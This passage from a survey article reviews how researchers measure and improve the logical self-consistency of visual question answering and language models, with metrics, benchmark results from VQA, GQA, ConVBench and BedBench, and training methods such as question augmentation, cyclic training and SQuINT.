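Some tolerance is reasonable, since "EU" is as good an answer as "the EU". But this rule also accepts ambiguous answers. The expected answer to "Who died in 1285?" is "Zhenjin". A model that selected the words "Kublai originally named his eldest son, Zhenjin" would pass, although its answer names both men. A model that selected the entire paragraph would always be scored as consistent.

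SQuAD's usual measure of partial matches, the F1 score, penalises extra words. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's words that are in the expected answer) and recall (the share of the expected words that the model includes). The seven-word answer above has a precision of 1/7 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.25, but it gets full credit under the overlap rule. The SQuAD consistency scores are therefore generous, and are not directly comparable with the scores for VQA, where a model has to give the right one of two answers.

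### Scoring a model against its own answers

Every formula above relies on official answers. A more direct test would check whether the model's other answers follow from its own source answer, right or wrong. For example, if the model says the rose is pink, it should answer "no" to "Is the rose red?".

*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) includes a test of this kind in BedBench, a benchmark about objects built from coloured blocks. Models count the blocks of each colour and, separately, name the most common colours. A model's counts imply which colours it should name, even if the counts are wrong. Across twelve models with publicly available weights, the two answers agreed for only 21.6% of objects, compared with 2.4% by chance.

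This works well because the second question stays the same whatever counts the model gives, so nobody has to write new questions for wrong answers. However, the comparison can't show which of two conflicting answers is wrong.

Gu and colleagues avoid official answers in a different way, by using the probabilities that a model assigns to each option of a multiple-choice question. Let *M*ₖ be the probability that the model chooses option *k*, and *Y*ₖ the probability that it answers "yes" when asked about that option alone. They first combine the yes/no answers into a joint score for each option:

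*J*ₖ = √(*Y*ₖ × the smallest value of (1 − *Y*ᵢ) among the other options)

This is high if the model answers "yes" for option *k* and "no" for all the others. The consistency score is the largest value of √(*M*ₖ*J*ₖ) across all options.

Suppose a model is asked the colour of a red rose, with the options red, white and pink, and it chooses pink with a probability of 0.8 and each of the others with 0.1. When asked about one colour at a time, it says "yes" to red with a probability of 0.9, to pink with 0.2 and to white with 0.1. Its score is about 0.34, which correctly reflects the conflict between its answers. If it had said "yes" to pink with a probability of 0.9 and to each of the others with 0.1, the score would be 0.85, even though pink is the wrong answer.

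A low score can also mean that the model is unsure, since spreading the probability over several options lowers the score even if the two formats agree. Across eleven models, Gu and colleagues found that the score had correlations of 0.96 and 0.97 with a measure of correctness on two sets of images. This makes the score useful for ranking models when there are no official answers, but it also suggests that the score adds little information about consistency beyond what correctness already shows.

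### Choosing a score

The pooled score is a good choice for finding out whether a model can use what it apparently knows, especially with separate results for each type of implication. GQA's version is better if some source questions have many more implied questions than others. In either case, the report should include the model's accuracy and the number of source questions it answered correctly.

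The conditional score of Kassner and colleagues is more informative than the 2023 ratio for measuring contradictions whether or not the source answer is correct, provided that equivalences count in both directions. The ratio is better for estimating how many of a test's known implications a model breaks. Neither can detect every conflict between two wrong answers. Doing so requires comparing the model's answers with each other, as BedBench does.

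Perfect consistency and robust accuracy suit applications where a single wrong answer makes the whole result unusable, such as filling in several related fields of a form from one photograph. These scores are comparable only between question sets of the same size. ConVBench's consistency score should be reported with robust accuracy. Average consistency provides almost no information beyond accuracy.

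Researchers could mostly avoid this choice by publishing, for each type of implication, how many pairs fall into each of the four combinations of right and wrong answers. Readers could then calculate the pooled score, the 2023 ratio and both ConVBench scores.

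## How often models contradict themselves, and why

In the earliest tests, from 2019, models that had answered a source question correctly got about a quarter of the implied questions wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues tested three VQA models: SAAA, Count (the model with the counting component from the bird example), and BAN, which matches words in the question with regions of the image. In 2020, Goel and colleagues applied the same rules to VQA v2.0. They tested BAN again, along with BUTD and Pythia, which had won the VQA competitions of 2017 and 2018.

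| Model | Year | Accuracy | Equivalence | Mutual exclusion | Necessary condition | Overall consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAAA | 2019 | 61.5% | 76.6% | 42.3% | 90.2% | 72.7% |
| Count | 2019 | 65.2% | 81.2% | 42.8% | 92.0% | 75.0% |
| BAN | 2019 | 64.5% | 73.1% | 50.4% | 87.3% | 72.5% |
| BUTD | 2020 | 63.6% | 64.3% | 59.8% | 71.1% | 65.3% |
| BAN | 2020 | 65.4% | 67.1% | 61.1% | 77.6% | 69.0% |
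| Pythia | 2020 | 64.7% | 69.7% | 67.7% | 76.4% | 70.0% |

All the implied questions have yes/no answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. The 2019 models did no better than that on mutual exclusion. More accurate models weren't reliably more consistent. In 2019, BAN was three percentage points more accurate than SAAA but had almost the same overall consistency.

Models also fail on implied questions written by people, so the odd wording of some generated questions is not the main reason for these failures. The 2019 models scored between 72.3% and 73.8% on implied questions written by crowd workers, about the same as on the generated ones. The 2020 models scored between 66.6% and 70.9% on the human-written VQA-Implications.

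Four reading comprehension models had similar scores on SQuAD:

| Model | F1 on SQuAD | Subject | Direct object | Adjective | Prepositional phrase | Overall consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.9 | 70.6% | 65.9% | 75.1% | 72.4% | 72.1% |
| BiDAF with ELMo | 81.3 | 71.2% | 69.3% | 75.8% | 72.8% | 72.9% |
| R-Net | 79.5 | 68.5% | 67.0% | 74.7% | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| Mnemonic Reader | 81.5 | 70.3% | 68.0% | 75.8% | 71.9% | 72.2% |

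Mnemonic Reader's F1 score was 3.6 points higher than BiDAF's, but its consistency was only 0.1 points higher. The true rates could be lower than measured because the scoring accepts any overlap with the expected answer, or higher because some questions have a second right answer that the scoring rejects. On questions written by crowd workers, the four models scored between 66.5% and 70.7%.

### GQA and ConVQA in 2019

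Hudson and Manning measured consistency on GQA for several baselines, two strong models and people:

| System | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for the type of question | 28.9% | 51.8% |
| Most common answer for the type and subject | 31.3% | 54.3% |
| Network that receives only the image | 17.8% | 62.4% |
| Network that receives only the question (LSTM) | 41.1% | 68.7% |
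| Simple network that receives both | 46.6% | 74.6% |
| BUTD | 49.7% | 78.7% |
| MAC | 54.1% | 81.6% |
| People | 89.3% | 98.4% |

Hudson and Manning's table lists a consistency of 68.7% for the LSTM, which means that it got about 31% of the implied questions wrong. Their supplement agrees with the table, giving a consistency range of 69% to 82% for deep learning models. They therefore overstate the problem when they write that models such as the LSTM "contradict themselves almost half the time". "Almost half" would be right for the two baselines that always give the most common answer.

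The LSTM doesn't receive the image as input, so it can only rely on patterns in the questions. Its score shows how well a model can do on this metric using those patterns alone. Ribeiro and colleagues found that SAAA, which does use the image, had nearly the same accuracy on GQA as the LSTM (41.4%), but its consistency was only 59.3%.

Ray and colleagues used ConVQA to test a version of BUTD trained on VQA v2.0. It answered every question correctly in 36.3% of the logical sets and 26.1% of the commonsense sets. Its accuracy on individual questions was 70.3% in the logical sets and 60.0% in the commonsense sets. If its errors were independent, a model with 60% accuracy would get every answer right in only about 17% of sets with 3.5 questions, the average per image in the commonsense part. The lower score on the commonsense sets therefore seems to come from more mistakes overall, not from a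 weaker connection between the answers.

### What always answering "yes" would score

The overall VQA scores are less impressive than they look, because a model could score about the same by answering "yes" to every question. It would fail only on the mutual exclusion questions.

The first uses the coverage of each type. The share is then

34.6 / (56.8 + 50.2 + 34.6) ≈ 24%

and always answering "yes" would score about 76%.

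The second works backwards from the published scores. If *E*, *M* and *N* are a model's scores on equivalences, mutual exclusion and necessary conditions, and each *w* is the share of that type in the test, then

overall score = *w*ᴇ*E* + *w*ᴍ*M* + *w*ɴ*N*

The three shares add up to 1, so they can be calculated from the scores of SAAA and Count alone. The share for mutual exclusion is about 28%, which would give the always-yes model a score of 72%. As a check, the same shares give an overall score of 72.7% for BAN, and the paper reports 72.5%.

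Both figures are estimates, because each model is tested on slightly different implied questions, depending on which source questions it got right, and a few equivalences have the answer "no". Still, all three models from 2019 scored within the estimated range of 72% to 76%, and the three from 2020 scored below it.

The mutual exclusion score is more informative because always answering "yes" would score zero on it. It still needs to be read together with another score, since always answering "no" would score 100%. One simple approach is to compare how often a model answers "yes" when the question names the right answer ("Is this a bathroom?") and when it names a rival ("Is this a kitchen?"). The first figure is the equivalence score, and the second is 100% minus the mutual exclusion score:

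| Model | "Yes" to the right answer | "Yes" to a rival | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAAA, 2019 | 76.6% | 57.7% | 18.9 |
| Count, 2019 | 81.2% | 57.2% | 24.0 |
| BAN, 2019 | 73.1% | 49.6% | 23.5 |
| BUTD, 2020 | 64.3% | 40.2% | 24.1 |
| BAN, 2020 | 67.1% | 38.9% | 28.2 |
| Pythia, 2020 | 69.7% | 32.3% | 37.4 |

A model that ignored the question would have a difference of zero, and a perfect one would have 100. All six models are above zero, so they take some account of what the question names. The comparison is rough because the two types of question don't always come from the same source questions, but it changes the ranking. Pythia has lower overall consistency than SAAA, yet it is about twice as good at telling the right answer from a rival. The results of the two tests of BAN also look less contradictory by this measure. The 2020 version answered "yes" less often to every type of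 question, which lowered its overall score even though it distinguished the answers slightly better.

### Vision-language models on ConVBench

The most direct recent figures come from ConVBench, which Jing and colleagues published in July 2026. Its consistency score counts pairs of questions that a model gets both right or both wrong, so the table below separates the two:

| Model | Both right (robust accuracy) | Only one right | Both wrong | Consistency |
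|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.0% | 23.2% | 5.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.8% | 25.0% | 4.2% | 75.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59.1% | 28.8% | 12.0% | 71.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.9% | 37.8% | 16.4% | 62.2% |
| InternVL3-14B | 34.5% | 43.9% | 21.6% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.8% | 46.7% | 20.6% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-tiny | 4.4% | 37.9% | 57.7% | 62.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 13.6% | 71.7% | 14.7% | 28.3% |

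All of these models came out in 2025 or earlier, so the figures do not describe the best models of late 2026. The figures also cannot be compared with the VQA scores from 2019, because the questions are harder and the formula is different.

GPT-4.1's consistency varied from 59.4% on commonsense questions to 85.0% on difficult counting questions.

It is worth asking how much of this inconsistency is just the result of ordinary mistakes. GPT-4.1 got about 82.7% of the individual questions right (the share of pairs with both right, plus half the share with one right). If its errors on the two questions were independent, it would get exactly one right in

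2 × 0.827 × 0.173 ≈ 29%

of pairs, compared with the actual 23.2%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the expected figure is 28% and the actual one 25.0%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they are 49% and 46.7%. The models were thus only a little more consistent than they would be if the two answers had nothing to do with each other. The calculation assumes that both questions in a pair are equally difficult. If one is easier, the expected figure rises and the answers are more closely connected than these numbers suggest.

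LLaVA-1.5-7B is probably an extreme case of such a difference, with much higher accuracy on one question format than on the other. It got about half of all the questions right. If the questions were equally difficult and its errors were independent, it would have got exactly one question right in about 50% of pairs, but it did so in 71.7%. Scores of, for example, 82% on one format and 17% on the other would produce almost exactly these results, even with independent errors.

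### Newer language models on logical rewordings

Tests of newer models mostly use text without images. For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 basic questions and four rewordings of each, and ran the test in April 2026. Most of the rewordings are logically equivalent to the original, but one reverses the answer, for example by changing "Is the ground wet?" to "Is the ground not wet?" A group of questions counts as consistent only if the model gets all five right, as with ConVQA's perfect consistency.

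| Model | Accuracy on the basic questions | Consistent groups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

The size of the groups doesn't explain GPT-5.4-mini's low score, because with 98.9% accuracy on every question and independent errors, it would have got all five right in about 95% of groups. Its failures were concentrated in two types of rewording. One is the contrapositive, which turns "If it is raining, the ground is wet" into "If the ground is not wet, it is not raining". GPT-5.4-mini got both the basic question and this version right in 72.4% of cases. The other is double negation, as in "Is it not the case that the ground is not wet?", where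 the figure was 84.6%. For the passive voice, which only changes the wording, it was 98.7%.

These questions don't depend on an image, and the relevant facts are usually in the prompt or common knowledge, so the errors on the rewordings must come from how models handle the language and logic. But the wording is often unnatural, and few people would ask a question with two or three stacked negations.

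More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score on groups with stacked negations from 50% to 94%, but lowered its score on groups about "all" and "some" from 92% to 20%. In the second case, GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions, and Gu and Chen count all 119 answers as wrong. Some of these answers could be defensible if the questions rely on inferring "Some A are B" from "All A are B", because in modern logic that inference is valid only if at least one A exists.

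Even newer models have trouble with negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tested six open models as well as GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, asking each question separately in its original and negated forms. A model contradicts itself if it gives the same answer to "Which city is the capital of France?" and "Which city is not the capital of France?" The models changed their answers in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases. When they did, the new answer was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city. The models could apparently produce suitable alternatives but often failed to account for the "not".

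### A preference for "yes"

One cause of contradictions is a tendency to answer "yes" regardless of the question. A model that answers "yes" to both "Is this a bathroom?" and "Is this a kitchen?" has contradicted itself even if it correctly identified the room. The original VQA data encouraged this tendency, since people rarely ask whether something is in a photograph unless it is there.

Vision-language models show the same tendency. *VaPR* (2025) tested versions of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL on NaturalBench, which combines pairs of similar images and questions. The models leaned towards "yes" even when the correct answer was "no".

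In an especially severe case, models accepted both a statement and its opposite. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested whether models respond consistently when a statement about where things are in an image is inverted. LLaVA-1.5-7B did so only 1.2% of the time and Qwen-VL-chat 3.1%. They also agreed with absurd statements 78% and 75% of the time, respectively. CLIP and SigLIP, which only score how well a text fits an image, were consistent 57.1% and 68.2% of the time. This suggests that the problem lies at least partly in how LLaVA and Qwen-VL-chat produce answers, not only in what they can extract from an image. Those two models date from 2023, so their results may not be typical of current models.

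A test can keep this bias toward "yes" from inflating scores by including as many "no" questions as "yes" questions. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) uses six benchmarks made of paired prompts, in which a small change to the image or the question changes the correct answer from "yes" to "no". A model that always answers "yes" gets half the prompts right but never a complete pair. The difference between its share of "yes" answers (100%) and the share of prompts where "yes" is correct (50%) measures the bias directly. The VQA implications aren't balanced this way, which is why always answering "yes" scores so high on them.

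### Questions of an unfamiliar kind

Some failures are too specific for a general preference for "yes" to explain. The three models tested by Ribeiro and colleagues did especially badly on "Are there *n* + 1 birds?" after correctly counting *n*:

| Model | All mutual exclusion questions | "Are there *n* + 1?" |
|---|---|---|
| SAAA | 42.3% | 35.3% |
| Count | 42.8% | 22.4% |
| BAN | 50.4% | 32.2% |

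Scores this far below 50% mean that the models answered "yes" most of the time. They had given the correct number just before, so an inability to count can't be the reason. Count, which has a component designed for counting, did worst. The models scored 7 to 20 percentage points lower on the number questions than on mutual exclusion questions in general, although a preference for "yes" should affect both.

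Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that these contradictions come from the training data. Numbers appear in 12.3% of the answers in VQA but in only 0.3% of the questions, so a model trained on it sees many examples of producing a number but very few of checking one in a question. If the model ignores the number, "Are there 2 birds?" becomes "Are there birds?", to which "yes" is the right answer. This explanation fits the results well, but the evidence for it is a correlation. A stronger test would vary how many training questions contain numbers and keep everything else the same.

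The pattern was similar in SQuAD, where all four models did worst on implied questions about direct objects, such as "What did Denmark join in 1972?" In the training data, about 12% of questions ask about a direct object or part of one, and 53% ask about a subject. The evidence that frequency explains the errors is weaker here, because the models did better on adjectives and prepositional phrases than on subjects, the most common type. The scoring rule may account for part of this difference. If the expected answer to "Which famine began in 1331?" is "Chinese", a model passes if it selects "the Chinese famine" or even a whole clause containing the word.

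Unfamiliar wording explains only part of the inconsistency. Hudson and Manning trained a version of MAC on GQA's functional programs instead of its English questions. The programs use a small, fixed vocabulary, while the English questions have synonyms and hundreds of patterns. Accuracy rose from about 54% to 59.7% and consistency from 81.6% to 85.9%, so using programs removed less than a quarter of the inconsistency. The remaining failures, about 14%, must have other causes, such as errors in recognising objects or failures to apply the same information to different questions.

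Goel and colleagues also tested BUTD, BAN and Pythia on rephrased versions of questions that the models had answered correctly. All three scored between 79% and 80%, compared with 65% to 70% on implied questions, even though implied questions need only a "yes" or "no" and so are easier to guess. Changing the form of a question seems to cause more errors than rewording it.

### Approximate counts and strong expectations

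In newer models, imprecise counting may also lead to contradictions about numbers. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contained a given number of objects, trying every number from 0 to 100. The model answered "yes" to a range of neighbouring numbers. The range was narrow for images with a few clearly visible umbrellas, but wider and less stable when there were more objects or they were harder to see.

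Some of these answers could be compatible, since an image with five umbrellas also contains three. But this doesn't apply to numbers above the true count. A model that reports five umbrellas and then answers "yes" when asked about six has made the same mistake as the 2019 models.

The cause may be different, however. When Che and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B up to ten black dots and asked for the number, it was right 76.1% of the time and within one of the right number 96.2% of the time. Its internal representations of images with one to four dots formed separate clusters, while those for larger numbers overlapped. This suggests that the model represents larger quantities only approximately, so it treats several neighbouring numbers as acceptable. The 2019 explanation concerns how models handle a number in the question, and both problems could occur in the same model.

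Models can also answer based on what is usual instead of what an image shows. *CounterCount* (2026) compares images showing the usual number of some feature with images altered to show a different number. For example, a model might answer that a dog has four legs when the picture shows five. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal images but 49.5% on the altered ones, and in 77% of the errors on altered images, the model gave the usual number. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on normal images, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones. Two open-weight models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, scored higher on the altered images, at 64.6% and 62.1%.

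These figures measure accuracy, not consistency. A model that answered every question as if the dog had four legs would be wrong but consistent. Contradictions arise when such an expectation affects one answer more than another. The model might answer "four" when asked how many legs the dog has, but mention the fifth leg when asked whether anything looks unusual.

### Having the information but not using it

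Most of these tests show that two answers conflict, but not where the process went wrong. The BedBench experiments, published in October 2026, come closer to explaining the conflict because they separate whether a model sees something from whether it uses what it sees.

Each BedBench object consists of 10 to 15 connected blocks in up to 12 colours, and the model is shown it from two opposite sides. In one task, the model has to count the blocks of each colour. People got every count right 93.3% of the time, but the best of 16 models did so only 7.2% of the time. In a second task, the model has to name the most common colours, which can be worked out from correct counts.

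The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, to count the blocks by colour, using 800 new objects. They adjusted only the part of the model that handles language and left the part that processes images unchanged. The share of objects for which it got every count right rose from 3.0% to 68.6%. They then asked the trained model for the most common colours, first from the images and then from a written list of counts without the images:

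| What the model received | Correct for all objects | Correct when its own counts were exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| The images | 35.0% | 40.8% |
| Its own counts as text | 74.2% | 99.4% |
| The true counts as text | 99.0% | |

The last column is the most revealing because it covers objects for which the model got every count right from the images. The model could also almost always find the highest number in a list. Yet when it had to identify the most common colours directly from the images, it was wrong more than half the time. These errors came from failing to combine counting and comparing numbers, not from being unable to do either.

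The 74.2% is also almost as high as the model's own counts allowed. Those counts pointed to the right colours 74.6% of the time, so nearly all the remaining errors came from wrong counts.

Training the model to count did little to make its answers agree. The colours it named matched the highest numbers in its own counts for 23.8% of objects before the training and 36.8% afterwards, although exact counts had become more than twenty times as common. One possible reason is that the training covered only the counting task, so the model may have learned a procedure for listing counts that it doesn't use when asked a different question.

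The 12 open-weight models had the same problem without this training. Their answers matched their own counts for only 21.6% of objects. The counts were usually wrong, but even in the 41 cases where a model got every count right, its answer about the most common colours disagreed with the counts 39% of the time.

The total number of blocks should equal the sum of the counts for each colour, which gives another check on consistency. The models' direct answers for the total matched that sum for 4.0% of objects, slightly less than the 5.4% expected by chance. The direct answers were correct 31.8% of the time, and the sums 3.8%. The models evidently didn't find the total by adding up their counts for each colour, and a correct answer to one question was little evidence that they would answer the other correctly.

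To test whether the information needed for counting was available to the language part of Qwen3.5-27B, the researchers trained a probe, a small separate model, to read the counts from the internal data at the point where image information enters that part. The probe recovered all the counts for 65.0% of objects, while the original model reported them correctly for 3.0%. Most of the information had therefore reached the language part, which didn't use it. A probe can extract information that a model has never learned to use, so this result doesn't mean that the model "knew" the counts in the ordinary sense. But the training results also support the conclusion that the information was available, because changing only the language part was enough to reach 68.6%.

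The objects are artificial, so the results may not carry over fully to questions about photographs, where a model is more likely to misidentify something. The researchers also ran the training experiment and the comparison with written counts on only one model. Three-dimensional views add further difficulty. When the researchers showed Qwen3.5-27B the same blocks as separate flat tiles, it got all the counts right for 52.4% of objects without any training, and most of its remaining errors came from confusing gold with yellow.

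If models contradict themselves because they don't work out the intermediate facts, reasoning before answering should help. It helped on one question but not on another. When the 12 open-weight models reasoned first, their answers about the number of different colours in an object agreed with their own counts for 55.1% of objects, up from 32.1%. Agreement on the most common colours rose only from 21.6% to 21.9%. Four proprietary models (GPT-5, Grok-4.20, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro), all using reasoning, did better on both questions, averaging 65.8% agreement on the number of colours and 39.0% on the most common ones.

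## Training models to answer implied questions consistently

In BedBench, training a model to count blocks did little to make its other answers agree with its counts. Since 2019, researchers have tried the more direct approach of training models on the implied questions themselves, first by adding them to the training data and later by also penalising contradictions or rewarding agreement.

### Adding implied questions to the training data

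Ribeiro and colleagues used their own generator to add one implication to the training data for each training question, if the rules could produce one. The model then trains on "How many birds? 1" and, for example, "Are there 2 birds? no". These are separate examples, and nothing in the training indicates that one follows from the other.

They tested the retrained models on new generated implications and on the implied questions that crowd workers had written:

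| Model | Accuracy (VQA) or F1 (SQuAD) | Generated questions | Human-written questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAAA (VQA) | 61.5 → 60.8 | 72.7% → 94.4% | 73.0% → 75.6% |
| Count (VQA) | 65.2 → 64.8 | 75.0% → 94.1% | 73.8% → 77.3% |
| BAN (VQA) | 64.5 → 64.6 | 72.4% → 95.0% | 72.3% → 77.9% |
| BiDAF (SQuAD) | 77.9 → 76.4 | 72.1% → 79.1% | 68.2% → 70.9% |
| BiDAF with ELMo (SQuAD) | 81.3 → 80.7 | 72.9% → 81.2% | 70.7% → 70.6% |
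| R-Net (SQuAD) | 79.5 → 79.5 | 70.9% → 79.8% | 66.5% → 68.1% |
| Mnemonic Reader (SQuAD) | 81.5 → 81.3 | 72.2% → 81.5% | 68.7% → 73.9% |

SAAA's failure rate fell from 27.3% to 5.6% on generated questions, but only from 27.0% to 24.4% on human-written ones. If SAAA had learned to work out what an answer implies, the two rates should have fallen by more similar amounts. Most of what it learned therefore seems to be specific to the question generator.

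Some of the generator's questions, such as "Is there a bench in the picture?", nearly always have the answer "yes", so a model can learn to answer "yes" without using the image. This shortcut doesn't help with human-written questions like "Do the buses have 2 levels?"

But the problem may be smaller than the gap suggests, because the crowd workers' questions also require different skills, such as handling negation. If some of the workers' unchecked implications are invalid, even a perfectly consistent model would score below 100%.

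On SQuAD the models improved less on the generated questions, by 7 to 9 percentage points. A model can't learn to answer "yes" when it has to select a span, and some generated questions have a second right answer that is scored as wrong. The results on human-written questions are mixed. Only 1,027 were available for SQuAD, so changes of one or two points could be due to chance, but Mnemonic Reader's gain of 5.2 points is more convincing.

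GQA's implied questions come from scene graphs rather than the rules used for VQA. SAAA's consistency on GQA rose from 59.3% to 64.7%, so some of the benefit carried over to questions generated in a different way. However, its accuracy fell from 41.4% to 40.4%, and its consistency was still below the 68.7% of the LSTM that never received the image.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that their method can add new biases to the data and can't cover every implication or wording. Ideally, a model would infer that a red rose is red without having seen that kind of implication in training.

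### Generating questions during training

Ray and colleagues tried to get more varied questions from a neural network called the Consistency Teacher Module, which has two parts. A question generator takes an image and a source question with its official answer, and produces a new question. A consistency checker, the classifier that did poorly on commonsense pairs, labels the VQA model's answer to the new question as consistent with the source pair, inconsistent or unrelated.

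Both parts learned mainly from the logical half of ConVQA. The researchers created inconsistent pairs for the checker by reversing yes/no answers and replacing the objects in a fact with others. One version of the generator also learned from related questions in Visual Genome.

In one example, the source pair is "Who is on court? Man":

1. The generator writes "Is tennis court empty?"
2. The VQA model answers "no".
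3. The checker compares this answer with the source pair and classifies the two as consistent.
4. If the VQA model's confidence in its answer is above 0.7, "no" becomes the correct answer for training, and the model learns from it as if it were part of the original data.

If the checker finds the pairs inconsistent or unrelated, the VQA model learns nothing from the new question. For example, after the source pair "What color is curtain? Brown", the model answered "yes" to "Is curtain white?", and the checker rejected the answer. Ray and colleagues explain that the right answer is unclear in such cases. The rule avoids training on bad answers, but the module never directly corrects a contradiction and only strengthens answers that the model already gives with some confidence.

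The checker's mistakes add noise. Ray and colleagues accepted only judgements it made with more than 90% confidence, but its precision at that threshold was 70.4%, so about three in ten were wrong.

They compared the module with ordinary fine-tuning (further training on the extra data) of a BUTD model. The table shows perfect consistency, the share of sets in which the model got every answer right:

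| Data used for further training | Module | Logical sets | Commonsense sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 36.3% | 26.1% |
| Commonsense ConVQA | No | 34.5% | 26.4% |
| Both parts of ConVQA | No | 54.7% | 24.7% |
| Both parts of ConVQA | Yes | 54.6% | 25.9% |
| Both parts and Visual Genome | No | 36.4% | 25.2% |
| Both parts and Visual Genome | Yes | 51.4% | 27.5% |

Fine-tuning on ConVQA greatly improved the logical scores, but the logical test questions come from the same templates as the training questions. No training scheme made much difference on the commonsense sets, which people wrote, and scores stayed between 24.7% and 27.5%. With 1,590 test images, chance could account for differences of one or two points. The commonsense training data was also small, with about 3.5 questions for each of 1,568 images.

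The module made a clear difference only when the training included Visual Genome questions. Adding them wiped out nearly all of the gain on the logical sets, and the module restored most of it. Its generator had learned from the logical questions, so it probably kept similar ones in the training.

In one published example, the model gave consistent but wrong answers after this training. It called a small child "large", then answered "no" when asked whether the child was small and "yes" when asked whether the child was large.

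### Cyclic training

Goel and colleagues connected a question generator to the VQA model in a loop. The model answers a question, the generator writes an implied question based on that answer, and the model then answers the new question.

The generator receives the model's internal representation of the question, the model's scores for all possible answers, and a setting that specifies which of the three types of implication to write. In an earlier version, the researchers gave it only the desired answer, "yes" or "no". When the answer was "yes", the generator tended to write a necessary condition, probably because a question like "Are there any birds?" is easier to generate than an equivalent of the source question.

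Training minimises the sum of three losses, which are numerical penalties for errors:

total loss = *L*(source answer) + 0.5 × *L*(wording of the implied question) + 1.5 × *L*(implied answer)

The generator learns its wording from the questions that the 2019 rules produced. Early in training its output is poor, so the loop starts only after 5,500 or 10,000 training steps, depending on the model. After that, the VQA model receives a generated question only if its cosine similarity to the question produced by the rules is at least 0.9.

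| Model | Equivalence | Mutual exclusion | Necessary condition | Human-written questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 64.3% → 88.5% | 59.8% → 77.0% | 71.1% → 96.7% | 67.1% → 74.4% |
| BAN | 67.1% → 89.3% | 61.1% → 79.8% | 77.6% → 97.9% | 66.6% → 74.6% |
| Pythia | 69.7% → 88.7% | 67.7% → 79.0% | 76.4% → 97.6% | 70.9% → 76.6% |

Accuracy on VQA v2.0 changed by less than one percentage point for all three models. The models also improved on mutual exclusion, so they did not just learn to say "yes" more often. Pythia said "yes" to the right answer 37 points more often than to a rival before the training, and 68 points more often afterwards. But the almost perfect scores on necessary conditions could come from the models learning that the answer to these questions is nearly always "yes".

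Performance on rephrased questions also improved, by 1.6 to 3.1 points, although the training included no rephrasings from that test. Some of the benefit therefore extended beyond yes/no questions.

Cyclic training, the more complicated method, did hardly any better than plain augmentation, which simply adds the rule-generated questions to the training data. On the human-written VQA-Implications, Pythia scored 76.55% with cyclic training and 76.19% with plain augmentation. The differences for BUTD and BAN were 0.14 and 0.28 points. On the rule-generated questions, plain augmentation was better for two of the three models.

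Goel and colleagues see the small advantage on human-written questions as evidence that their models generalise better. All three models show this advantage, but it is too small to matter much in practice. The similarity filter probably explains why it is so small. They introduced a generator because augmentation limits a model to a fixed set of questions, but their filter discards generated questions that differ much from that set.

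### Connecting questions to their sub-questions

Another approach is to train a model to use the same evidence for related questions. Selvaraju and colleagues developed SQuINT (Sub-Question Importance-aware Network Tuning) for models with attention, a mechanism that weights each region of an image by its importance to the question.

For example, a model wrongly answered "no" to "Is the man airborne?" while attending to largely irrelevant parts of the picture. When asked whether his feet were on the ground, the same model attended to his feet. SQuINT trains the model to look at the feet for both questions. If *A*ₘ and *A*ₛ are the attention weights for the main question and the sub-question, the loss is

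*L* = MSE(*A*ₘ, *A*ₛ) + 0.1 × *L*(main answer, using *A*ₛ) + *L*(sub-question answer)

MSE is the mean squared error, which is zero when the two sets of weights are identical. In the middle term, the model has to answer the main question using the attention from the sub-question. Once trained, it doesn't need sub-questions to answer a main question.

The results for Pythia on VQA-Introspect separate the effect of the new loss from that of the extra data:

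| | Pythia | With sub-questions as data | With SQuINT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 64.95% | 64.60% | 64.73% |
| Sub-question right when main question right | 71.73% | 76.20% | 76.84% |
| Same, with balanced sub-questions | 75.67% | 74.58% | 75.76% |
| Attention correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

The data alone provided 4.5 of the 5.1 points gained, and SQuINT added the other 0.6. On a balanced set designed to prevent models from scoring well by exploiting answer biases, SQuINT gained only 0.1 points over the original model. This suggests that Pythia mostly learned which answers are common for sub-questions.

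The training seems to have made Pythia better at sub-questions in general, and not specifically at connecting them to its main answers. On sub-questions whose main question it had answered incorrectly, its accuracy rose from 57.6% to 64.3% with the extra data and to 64.8% with SQuINT. It improved at least as much on these as on sub-questions whose main question it had answered correctly.

Jing and colleagues, who built GQA-Sub in 2022, had their model answer sub-questions at intermediate steps while processing the main question. They also added a penalty that applies when the model gives the correct answer to the main question a higher probability than the correct answer to a sub-question:

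*L* = max(log *p*(main) − log *p*(sub), 0)

The idea is that a model should be at least as sure that there is a bird as it is that there are elephants to the right of the white bird.

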